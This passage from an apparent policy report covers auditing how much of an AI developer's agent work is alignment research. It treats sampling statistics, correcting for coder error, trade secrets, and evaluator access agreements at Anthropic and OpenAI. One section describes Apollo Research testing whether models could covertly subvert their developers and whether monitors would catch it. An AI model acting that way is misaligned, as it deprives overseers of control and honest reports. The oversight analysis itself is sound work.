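Coders' mistakes don't cancel out, even when they are honest. If alignment work is rare, coders have many more chances to mistake capabilities tasks for alignment than the reverse. An auditor can correct for this using the coders' measured sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of alignment tasks that they label as alignment, and specificity is the proportion of all other tasks that they label as something else.

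Let *p* be the true alignment share. The coders' measured share *q* has two parts, the alignment tasks that they recognise and the other tasks that they mislabel:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

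Suppose a developer claims that 20% of its agents' tokens go to alignment. The auditor makes 400 token-weighted draws, and the coders label exactly 20% of them as alignment. This looks like a perfect confirmation. But earlier tests have shown that the coders' sensitivity is 85% and their specificity is 92%, so the corrected share is

*p* = (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.77 = 15.6%.

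The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the 3.9 points by 0.77. If the auditor knows the two error rates exactly, the new margin is 5.1 points, and the range runs from 10.5% to 20.7%.

The developer's claimed 20% is just inside the range, so the audit hasn't refuted the claim, though it has made it less likely. If the true share were 20%, these coders should have labelled about 23.4% of the draws as alignment, and they would have labelled 20% or fewer only about 6% of the time. An auditor should report that the best estimate is 15.6% and that the claim is near the top of the range. With about 530 draws and the same measured share, the range would no longer include 20%.

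In practice the auditor doesn't know the exact error rates and has to estimate them from tasks whose purpose is already certain, such as those in the sealed test set described earlier. If the rates come from 200 known alignment tasks and 200 others, the margin grows from 5.1 points to 6.6. Even with unlimited draws, a test set of that size would leave a margin of about 4 points, so at some point the auditor should spend money on a larger test set instead of more draws.

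Specificity matters much more than sensitivity when alignment is a small part of the work. If the true share were 6%, coders with the rates above would report 12.6%, more than double, even if nobody tried to deceive them. The table applies the correction to a measured share of 6%, with sensitivity fixed at 85%.

| Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99% | 6.0% |
| 97% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
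| 92% | Below zero |

The estimated share is negative because coders with this specificity would label at least 8% of tasks as alignment even if the company did no alignment work, and they labeled only 6%. The true share can't be negative, so either the sample was unlucky or the specificity estimate is too low. Anthropic's published 6% for safety research came from a classifier, and readers can't interpret a number that small without knowing how often the classifier labels other work as safety research.

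Counting doubtful cases as capabilities work has a statistical advantage here. Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives to false negatives when they classify capabilities work, because they want to restrict it. Coders who follow that preference will have high specificity for alignment and lower sensitivity. If the true alignment share were 6%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99% would produce a measured share of 5.1%. This only slightly understates the company's alignment share, and the auditor can then correct it upward.

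The test set used for the correction should have the same mix of task sizes as the token-weighted draws, because coders may find large tasks easier to sort than small ones. If the codebook has a "both" category, the auditor has to apply the correction formula twice, once for "alignment" alone and once for "alignment" and "both" together, because the coders' error rates will differ between the two.

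The greatest danger is a test set that contains only honest tasks. If the company has been disguising its capabilities work, the coders' specificity will be lower on the real sample than on the test. If it is 85% instead of 92%, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of 7.1%, and an auditor who assumed 92% would report more than twice that. The test set should therefore include disguised tasks. If the auditor can't tell how much disguise to expect, it is more honest to publish the result for several values of specificity than to choose one.

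### The chance of meeting a hidden project

An auditor may also want to know whether the company is running a particular kind of project that it hasn't disclosed, such as a large effort to speed up training under the name of oversight research. If the project uses a fraction *f* of all tokens, each token-weighted draw has a chance of 1 − *f* of missing it. The chance that at least one of *n* draws lands on it is

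1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a project that uses 0.5% of the tokens, 400 draws give an 87% chance of including at least one of its tasks, and 600 draws give a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ *f* draws, where *f* is the project's share of the tokens. These figures depend on weighting the draws by task size. If the project's tokens were all in 20 tasks out of a million, a simple random sample of 600 tasks would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

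These figures assume that the project is on the full list and that the coders recognise it. If the coders had an independent 50% chance of recognising each of its tasks, the probability of discovery in 600 draws would fall from 95% to 78%. But the chances would not be independent. All the tasks in a project may come with the same cover story, and coders who believe it once will probably believe it every time. Additional draws would then add almost nothing, and the auditor would learn more by following one task's output to see who used it.

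The same arithmetic applies to Dean and Larsen's compute-weighted public sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects. If all 30 really were non-capabilities work, readers could conclude with 95% confidence that capabilities work made up less than 10% of the category's compute. In their example the category is 4% of the company's compute, so the undetected capabilities work would be at most 0.4% of the total. This result depends on the project descriptions being accurate, and a reader of a short description is far less likely to notice a disguised project than an auditor with the transcripts.

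Finding a hidden project and estimating an effort share are different tasks. A project that used 0.5% of the tokens would be a serious discovery if the company had denied its existence, but reclassifying it from alignment to capabilities would lower the alignment share by only half a percentage point. The auditor should therefore report such a project separately and shouldn't rely on the percentage to reveal it.

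### Why the auditor has to draw the sample

All of this depends on the tasks having been selected at random. A company that chose 400 tasks from the invented log could hand over all 300 alignment tasks and 100 others, for an alignment share of 75%. No auditor would accept that, but smaller manipulations are harder to detect. A company could privately draw 20 random samples and submit the one with the most alignment work. If the true share was 20% and each sample contained 400 draws, this would add nearly 4 percentage points to the estimated share on average. Every record would be genuine, and the company could truthfully say that a computer had picked them at random.

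The auditor should generate the random numbers after the company has closed the list. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, where the company publishes the sampled projects first, the auditor would need to rerun the draw as well as check the descriptions of the selected projects.

An auditor can't reliably estimate effort from samples that companies draw for other purposes. According to IT之家, Anthropic's system for reviewing finished agent work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers. This is a sound way to look for misconduct, but if 10 of the 50 involved alignment research, an auditor couldn't infer that alignment was 20% of the agents' work. Alignment researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so their transcripts may be flagged more often.

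A company might also refuse to hand over some of the sampled tasks. The auditor shouldn't replace them with new draws, because the refusals are unlikely to be random. If 20 of 400 tasks are missing, the auditor can calculate the share twice, counting the missing tasks first as capabilities and then as alignment. The two results will differ by 5 points, which is more than the sampling margin, so the company has a reason to keep refusals rare.

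### When related tasks count for less

To sort a task, an auditor often has to read its parent task and learn about the project. The auditor might save time by drawing 40 projects and reading 10 tasks in each, instead of drawing 400 tasks from the whole list. But the estimate would be much less precise, because a support task takes the category of its project, so the 10 tasks drawn from a project on deception will mostly have the same label.

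Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if tasks in the same project are no more alike than tasks in different projects, and 1 if tasks in the same project always have the same label. Reading *m* tasks in each project multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, assuming that the projects are of similar size. With 10 tasks per project and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 400 tasks give about as much precision as 73 independent ones. For a share of 20%, the margin of error grows from 3.9 points to 9.2. If ρ is 1, the auditor has in effect read 40 tasks, and the margin is 12.4 points.

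The auditor can avoid this loss by drawing all 400 tasks independently from the whole list, even though some will fall in the same project. Reading them takes longer because the auditor has more projects to understand. A compromise is to draw many projects and read only two or three tasks in each.

Coders can make related mistakes even when the draws are independent. Suppose one preference-training project uses 10% of all tokens. About 40 of the 400 draws will land in it, and if the coders misunderstand the project, they will probably mislabel all 40. The alignment share would then be wrong by 10 points, far outside the reported margin. The correction formula won't fix this, because it assumes that the coders' average error rates apply to the sample, and a single large project can move the sample's error rates far from that average. For a project this large, the auditor should show how the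 final range would change if the coders had labeled it the other way.

### How often to repeat the audit

An annual audit would be too slow. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If an auditor had measured the agents' share of effort in February and published it in August, the figure would have been out of date. Dean and Larsen's two-week interval is feasible for totals that a company's software can compile, but hard for auditors who have to read transcripts and question researchers.

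Frequent small audits are also bad at detecting change. If an auditor makes 400 draws in each of two quarters and the measured share is near 20% both times, the margin on the difference is about 5.5 points before correcting for coding errors and 7.2 points after. A real fall from 20% to 14% could easily be mistaken for sampling noise. Using the same coders and rules in both quarters helps a little, because a constant bias affects both results similarly, but it doesn't cancel completely. With the error rates used above, a real fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of 7.7.

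A better plan is to draw continuously and report at longer intervals. The auditor might make 100 draws a month and publish a result every quarter, weighting each month by its number of tokens. At a measured share of 20%, the corrected margin would be about 5.9 points for each quarter and 2.9 points for the year. The workload seems manageable compared with the roughly 650 transcripts Anthropic's staff already review each quarter, although sorting a task by purpose may take longer than checking it for misconduct.

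Continuous draws would also make it harder for a company to prepare for the audit. If it knows that the auditor will examine the second week of July, it can postpone a training run and give the alignment team more chips that week. Anthropic's own compute figures cover a single week. There is no evidence that the company arranged that week to look good, but a reader can't rule that out from the figures alone. With draws from every week of the year, a company would have to keep up the appearance all year, which would be harder than doing the alignment work.

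## What task records would give away

Auditors have to read task records to sort a sample, and many of those records describe research that the developer is keeping secret from competitors. Developers tend to call this material confidential or commercially sensitive, and much of it would probably legally qualify as trade secrets. Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to auditors than one might expect.

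### Trade secrets and auditors

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) protects almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar test. It also covers secret combinations of known parts, so a training recipe could qualify even if every technique in it came from a published paper.

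IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) notes that US courts have accepted secrets that gave their owner only a "slight" advantage. The owner's precautions don't have to be "heroic", but they should match the value of the secret. European companies have had less guidance about which precautions are reasonable. The law firm Winston & Strawn found little case law on the question while the EU trade secrets directive was still new.

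A developer that emailed its records to anyone who asked could lose trade secret protection for them. If it shows them to a few named auditors, under a confidentiality agreement and on machines it controls, it is still treating them as secret. An auditor who passed on a secret without permission would commit misappropriation under US law and act unlawfully under the directive. This would probably be true even if the auditor had memorised the secret rather than copied it. Under a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets (*23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*), and a contract can put an auditor under a duty similar to an employee's.

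So the law gives a developer good reason to insist on a strict contract, but little reason to refuse an audit. The practical worry is that a lawsuit can't undo a leak. According to the directive's preamble, the owner of a secret can't regain its earlier position after public disclosure. A quiet leak to one competitor may be impossible to prove, because the competitor can claim that it discovered the method independently, and independent discovery is legal.

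If a law required the audit, the disclosure would be lawful under the directive, but the auditor would still have a duty of confidentiality. The directive also protects people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest. An auditor probably couldn't rely on this protection to publish a low alignment share against the company's wishes, since doing little alignment work isn't in itself misconduct. The auditor would have a stronger case if the company had given a regulator a false figure.

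### One record, field by field

The table shows part of an invented task record for an agent that is helping to choose the mix of training data for a company's next model.

| Field | Entry | What a rival could learn | Helps to show purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Raise generated mathematics problems from 15% to 30% of the data and retrain the 8-billion-parameter test model | The method and the size of the test model | Yes |
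| Parent task | Settle the data mix before the main training run on March 9 | The schedule for the next model | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Four other mixes made the model worse at writing | Which experiments failed | Somewhat |
| Tool calls | Names of datasets and training settings | How to copy the method | Somewhat |
| Output | Better at mathematics, no worse at writing | That the method works | Somewhat |
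| Project code | Next model, with 1.1 million chip-hours left | The compute budget | Yes |
| Chip-hours | 13,300 | The scale of the experiment | Hardly |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

The record doesn't include the amount of training data, but a rival could estimate it. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of data. If the rival guesses that the company's chips do 400 trillion useful operations a second, 13,300 chip-hours come to about 1.9 × 10²² operations. Dividing by six and by 8 billion parameters gives about 400 billion tokens. A developer that removes sensitive numbers one at a time therefore has to check whether a reader could calculate each one from the numbers left in the record.

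The four failures have some value too, and neither legal definition requires a secret to come from a successful experiment. If each failed experiment also used 13,300 chip-hours, a rival that skipped all four would save 53,200 chip-hours, or about $160,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. That is a small sum for a large developer, but if each experiment took a week and they had to run one after another, the rival would also save a month, which matters much more. Using the records this way would also be hard to detect, because skipping an experiment leaves no copied code.

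Aggregate figures can also be revealing, and Chan and colleagues rated data on the distribution of compute as highly sensitive. Suppose a company reported every two weeks what share of its compute went to large training runs, and that share jumped from 10% to 45%. Its competitors would infer that it had started training its next model and could guess when it would finish. Even an annual total may reveal a project's budget if that project is the only one in its category, so auditors should merge very small categories before publishing.

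A single quarterly figure for alignment gives away much less. Anthropic volunteered safety's share of its research compute in September 2026, but a month later its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. The sensitive information is presumably more detailed. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the internal data that Anthropic showed METR included training compute in each domain and forecasts of a future model's metrics. A rival could learn far more from those than from one percentage.

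### Staff, customers and security

Sharing task records with outsiders other than competitors is also a concern, because a transcript may contain a researcher's name, her working hours and a colleague's blunt opinion of her code. Auditors need to know which tasks came from the same person, but a code number is enough unless they need to interview her. A confidentiality agreement doesn't determine whether the company may share such details, because the directive leaves data-protection law in force.

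Research records may also include information about customers. An agent investigating a bad answer might read the customer's conversation with the model, and the customer's agreement is with the developer, not the auditor. Transcripts can also contain passwords, descriptions of unfixed security flaws, or the location of the model's weights (the files that contain its parameters). These would be more useful to a thief than to an ordinary competitor. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some of a developer's material, which could limit who can serve as an auditor.

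Software can remove most passwords and customer details before anyone reads the records. This barely affects the audit, because a password almost never shows whether a task was alignment work. Removing a description of the method would affect the audit more, because the description can help auditors classify the task.

### Five ways to shield the content

| Method | What the auditor can still verify | What the auditor has to trust |
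|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | The wording of each sampled record, its parent task and its later use | That the developer's systems display genuine records, unless fingerprints confirm it |
| Removing details first | Whether the remaining text fits the label | That the missing text would not change the label |
| Running the auditor's classifier inside the developer and exporting only totals | The totals, if the auditor controls the program and its input | That nobody tampered with the run, and that the classifier isn't fooled by disguised tasks |
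| Using staff barred from work for rivals | Whatever the developer lets them read | Nothing extra, though the developer has to trust the staff |
| Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs | That a particular program produced the totals from particular records | That the records are honest and the program sorts them correctly |

Reading on the premises preserves the most evidence, because an auditor there can trace a task's purpose through other records or ask the researcher in person. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company devices as an alternative, and would let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a stricter agreement. These precautions stop auditors from copying records, but auditors can still remember details as short as the data mix in the invented record, which is one sentence long.

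That is the reason to restrict who the auditors are. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members read the other company's confidential data and stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. This is harder to arrange for a task audit, because the people best able to recognise a disguised training experiment have often worked for a developer, or would like to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. A year might be enough to protect most experimental results, given how quickly the field moves, but perhaps not a long-term research plan. Brundage and colleagues also mention the worry that information could spill from one company to another through a shared auditor.

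METR (2026), which works with several developers, described its own precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest for material siloed within the organisation. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its security measures have contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date but not how well they work over the following months.

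METR also warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, since this reveals information by exclusion. Task auditors could easily make the same mistake. If an auditor denies in March and April that a developer has begun a large training run, then declines to comment in May, competitors will correctly infer that the run has begun. To avoid this, the auditor should decline to comment every time.

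Removing details before auditors see the records is much less intrusive, but the developer decides what to remove. The auditors could ask to see the originals of 40 randomly chosen records out of 400. If none of the 40 contained a misleading cut, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of all the records did. That offers little reassurance when the figure they are checking is Anthropic's 6%. Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. A summary could keep a task's apparent purpose and omit its method, but the auditors would have to trust that the summary didn't repeat a cover story.

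If a classifier runs inside the developer and reports only totals, no outsider has to read the task records. The auditors could mix in test records with known labels to check that the classifier ran properly. But the totals don't show why the classifier chose a label, and a company that obtained a copy could reword its task instructions until the classifier labeled them "alignment". So the auditors would need to keep the classifier secret from the company, in addition to not seeing the records themselves.

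Secure hardware is meant to do both. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, which is called attestation. The developer would put in the records and the auditor the classifier, and only the totals would come out. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in tests of such an arrangement. The tests used PySyft software and enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

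A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer would publish fingerprints of the records and the classifier, then compute a proof that this classifier, applied to these records, gives the published total. Anyone could check the proof without seeing a record. Producing the proof takes far more processing than running the classifier, which is a serious obstacle because agents' transcripts are long. In the simplest arrangement, the developer also needs its own copy of the classifier and could use it to practise evading detection.

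Neither cryptography nor secure hardware can establish that an instruction was honest. Even a perfect proof that a program labelled 6% of the records "alignment" would not prove that 6% of the work was alignment. Both techniques are better suited to verifying facts about computation, such as which program a chip ran and for how long. Brundage and colleagues give an example of this kind for their highest level of assurance, which is confirming that a company obeyed limits on further training of its models. They thought that level might become feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

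### Secrecy against proof of purpose

If the company removed the method, the model's size, the date and the budget from the invented record, the instruction might read, "Change the setting, retrain the test model and report the result," which an alignment researcher could also have written. The mathematics data and the approaching main run marked the task as capabilities work, but they are also what a competitor would most like to know. The central conflict in a task audit is that the details that show a task's purpose are often the ones a competitor would want.

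The conflict is less severe for tasks that the company itself calls alignment work. Developers publish a good deal of their alignment research, and those tasks are also where an auditor would look for false labels. Suppose a company reports that alignment took 12% of its agents' chip-hours. The auditors draw 200 tasks from that category, weighted by chip-hours, read them in full and agree with the label on 150. They can then report that genuine alignment work took at least 9%, give or take 0.7 points for sampling error, without having read a single record from the capabilities side. (They would still need to check the total chip-hours, and to correct for their own sorting mistakes.)

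Dean and Larsen's public sample works similarly. The 9% is a minimum because the capabilities category might contain some alignment work, but the company would have a strong reason to point that out. If the company refused to show some "alignment" records because they were too valuable to competitors, the auditors would have some reason to move those tasks to the "both" category.

Auditors can test a claim such as "at least a tenth of our agents' work is alignment" with only a minimum estimate. If they want a full estimate, or suspect that the company is concealing a particular capabilities project, they need the sensitive records.

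### Seeing everything and publishing only totals

As a compromise, auditors could read everything but publish only the effort share, its margin of error and a description of the method. Anthropic prefers a similar arrangement for its evaluators generally, in which they get deep access to its information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Developers have a fairly good case for withholding these details. The public wants to know the share and has no obvious need to know how the systems are built. Helping competitors could also do harm beyond lost revenue if it led everyone to build more capable systems sooner. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, made this argument in a December 4 letter to a House of Commons committee. The committee had asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic, from which the company had removed material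 that could accelerate other developers. White refused, but accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Evaluators can contradict a company publicly without revealing its secrets. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor could similarly announce, without describing any experiment, that the figure a developer claimed was 20% was really 8%.

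Critics reply that the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to read an investigation's evidence and form their own views, because otherwise it is hard to tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She accepts that intellectual property makes some redactions necessary. She adds that developers learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish, so secrecy also harms safety.

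Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, raised a different objection in his reply to White the same day. He recognised the case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but argued that the committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for the full report by December 11. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if that were the only way to get a report, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

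Giving the auditor full access and publishing totals resolves the conflict between secrecy and proof of purpose only for the auditor, who can read the mathematics instruction and label it correctly. Everyone else must trust the auditor's labels. Readers of company accounts accept a similar arrangement, but financial auditors follow settled standards and can lose their licences. Task auditors would be using a new codebook, and even careful coders may often disagree when applying it.

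The public could rely less on one auditor's word even while the records stay confidential. The auditors could publish the codebook, the coders' rates of agreement and error, and invented tasks that resemble the hardest real ones. A second team, chosen by somebody other than the developer or the first auditor, could sort the same sample and publish its own figure. A regulator or parliamentary committee could read the disputed records in confidence. After two or three years, the data mix in the invented record would probably be worthless to a rival, and the auditors could then publish the real instruction next to the label they had given it.

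## The terms on which auditors are let in

Even a careful auditor can report only what the contract with the developer allows. For a task audit, the contract has to settle what the auditors may see, who picks the sample, who may narrow or end the work, who controls publication, who pays, and what follows from a bad finding. Bad terms on any one of these can ruin the audit, even if the developer is generous about the rest. If auditors may read every record but the company picks the 400 that they read, the company has largely determined what they will find. Letting auditors draw their own sample is little better if the company can then delete the result from their report.

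### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the fullest framework for matching an auditor's access to the strength of the conclusion, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The last column of the table extends their levels to task audits.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could say about an effort share |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The records that the company gave us show 6% |
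| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole company | Records that we drew ourselves, from a list that we compared with the compute bills, show 6% |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover the full range of systems and processes | Budgets, messages and code also support the labels behind the 6% |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously and rule out materially significant deception | The share is 6%, and the company isn't disguising enough work to change that |

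In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought every frontier developer should meet AAL-1 and the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2. An audit at AAL-2 would probably be enough to test a claim as loose as Amodei's "substantial fraction". A legal minimum is harder to check because it would give companies a reason to disguise capabilities work, which auditors at AAL-2 can't rule out.

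In their framework, Brundage and colleagues also list compute allocation and staff interviews among the things auditors should have access to. They want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, and companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. At present, however, developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

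### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

METR called its access to internal data unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the data included metrics on pretraining (a model's first and longest stage of training) and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

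Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Even so, METR got more access than it expected. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

The access revealed uncertainty that outsiders could not have found in Anthropic's public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up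 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. A developer could similarly describe its alignment effort with a true but misleading statement, and only somebody who had seen the underlying number could object.

### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to the question a task audit would answer. Bot Mutiny, summarising METR's report, says that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason and doesn't mention another evaluator taking over the check. No outsider appears to have verified the 6% share for safety research that Anthropic published in September.

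Since METR had no conclusion yet, Anthropic can't have been suppressing one. There are also innocent explanations, as a team of two and a half people may have had too much to do, or Anthropic may have preferred to leave the check to the embedded evaluators, who it had promised would monitor its compute figures. But Anthropic knew its own numbers throughout, so it was better placed than METR to guess what the check would find. Anthropic gave no reason, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

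A company's right to cancel an audit can bias the public record even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a company claims an alignment share of 10% when the true share is 8%, and cancels any audit heading for a result below 10%. With 400 draws per audit, roughly one audit in twelve will show 10% or higher by chance, and the public will see only those audits.

Secrecy about cancellations makes this possible. In METR's case, the public learned that a check had been planned and dropped, which is much better than hearing nothing. It would be better still if auditors announced the scope before starting, because the company would then have to explain any change publicly when it happened.

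### Anthropic's redactions

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it saw but couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods become for a given amount of compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

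METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second reader is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

Anthropic said it made these redactions because the material could help other developers move faster. Its UK head, White, later gave the Commons committee the same reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions publicly. Brinsa, drawing on an Associated Press report, says that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

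McCandlish's defence is reasonable for estimates of algorithmic progress, which could show a competitor what research is most productive. It is much weaker for the evidence behind an effort share. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning how often the coders mistook capabilities tasks for alignment, or what share of the work fell into the "both" category. But a right to redact any non-public information covers those figures too. A company could leave a measured share of 20% in the report and remove the error rates needed to correct it to 15.6%.

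Broad control over disclosure can do less damage than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and those companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. How much a redaction right keeps from readers therefore depends on how the company uses it, which nobody can know when signing the contract.

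### Which terms covered which work

METR did at least three kinds of work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, on different terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto publication, while METR's November report describes a right to redact anything non-public. These accounts of Anthropic's power over METR's reports seem to conflict, but they most likely describe different agreements.

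| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, published September 1 | Anthropic's answers and benchmark scores, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Assessment of research speed, August 12 to October 29 | Extensive internal data, a private risk report and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
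| Embedded evaluation, announced October 15 | Employee-like access for six METR staff | No veto, but could require some redactions |

METR (2026) disclosed the editing arrangement for Mythos 5.1 at the top of its summary, under the heading "Note on independence". That work relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The broad right to redact in the middle row also covered the companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR said in that review that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

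Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement while the assessment of research speed was still under way. Anthropic says it can require only narrow redactions from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators also received workspace and company equipment. The November assessment shows that a METR report published after October 15 doesn't necessarily fall under the newer terms, so each report has to state which agreement applied.

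The October terms are better for an effort-share audit, but other evaluators don't automatically get them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It gives these other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. An auditor with METR's access but another evaluator's publication rights could learn the effort share and be unable to publish it.

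Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the importance of evaluators' expertise and the need for repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. A task audit would be repeatable if a second team using the same sample and codebook could get nearly the same share.

### OpenAI's agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

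METR's part comes closest to the sampling that a task audit needs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It may sample checkpoints, monitoring records and rollouts, which are transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks during training or testing. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches within the limits of the agreed run, access and resources.

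METR's access to OpenAI's agent records is a valuable precedent because it lets an outsider choose which records to read. But METR is sampling to find misbehaviour, so it should look where misbehaviour is likely. Suppose it searched for rollouts in which the model mentioned its monitor and found deception in 40 of 200. That would be an important finding about the model, but a sample chosen this way wouldn't show how OpenAI divides its research.

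Rollouts are also the wrong kind of record for auditing effort. They show a model practising or being tested, while task records show an agent doing work that somebody at the company wanted done. One very large training run might produce millions of rollouts, all for a single research project. To audit effort, METR would need much broader permission to sample the research agents' own sessions across the whole company, though the software for reading the transcripts might be similar.

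Over four months, a team of six from Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage such subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

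Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even of evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's own announcement, the company can also request delays to publication.

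The rule about staff interviews would matter most to a task audit. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Asking the requester is sometimes the only way to learn what a task was for. Suppose 30 of 400 labels depended entirely on what researchers had said, and OpenAI declined to attest to any of them. If the auditors had to treat those tasks as unclassified, the range for the alignment share would widen by 7.5 percentage points, nearly twice the usual sampling margin. But the rule also helps auditors in one way, because a company that has formally attested to a false statement can't later dismiss it as one employee's misunderstanding.

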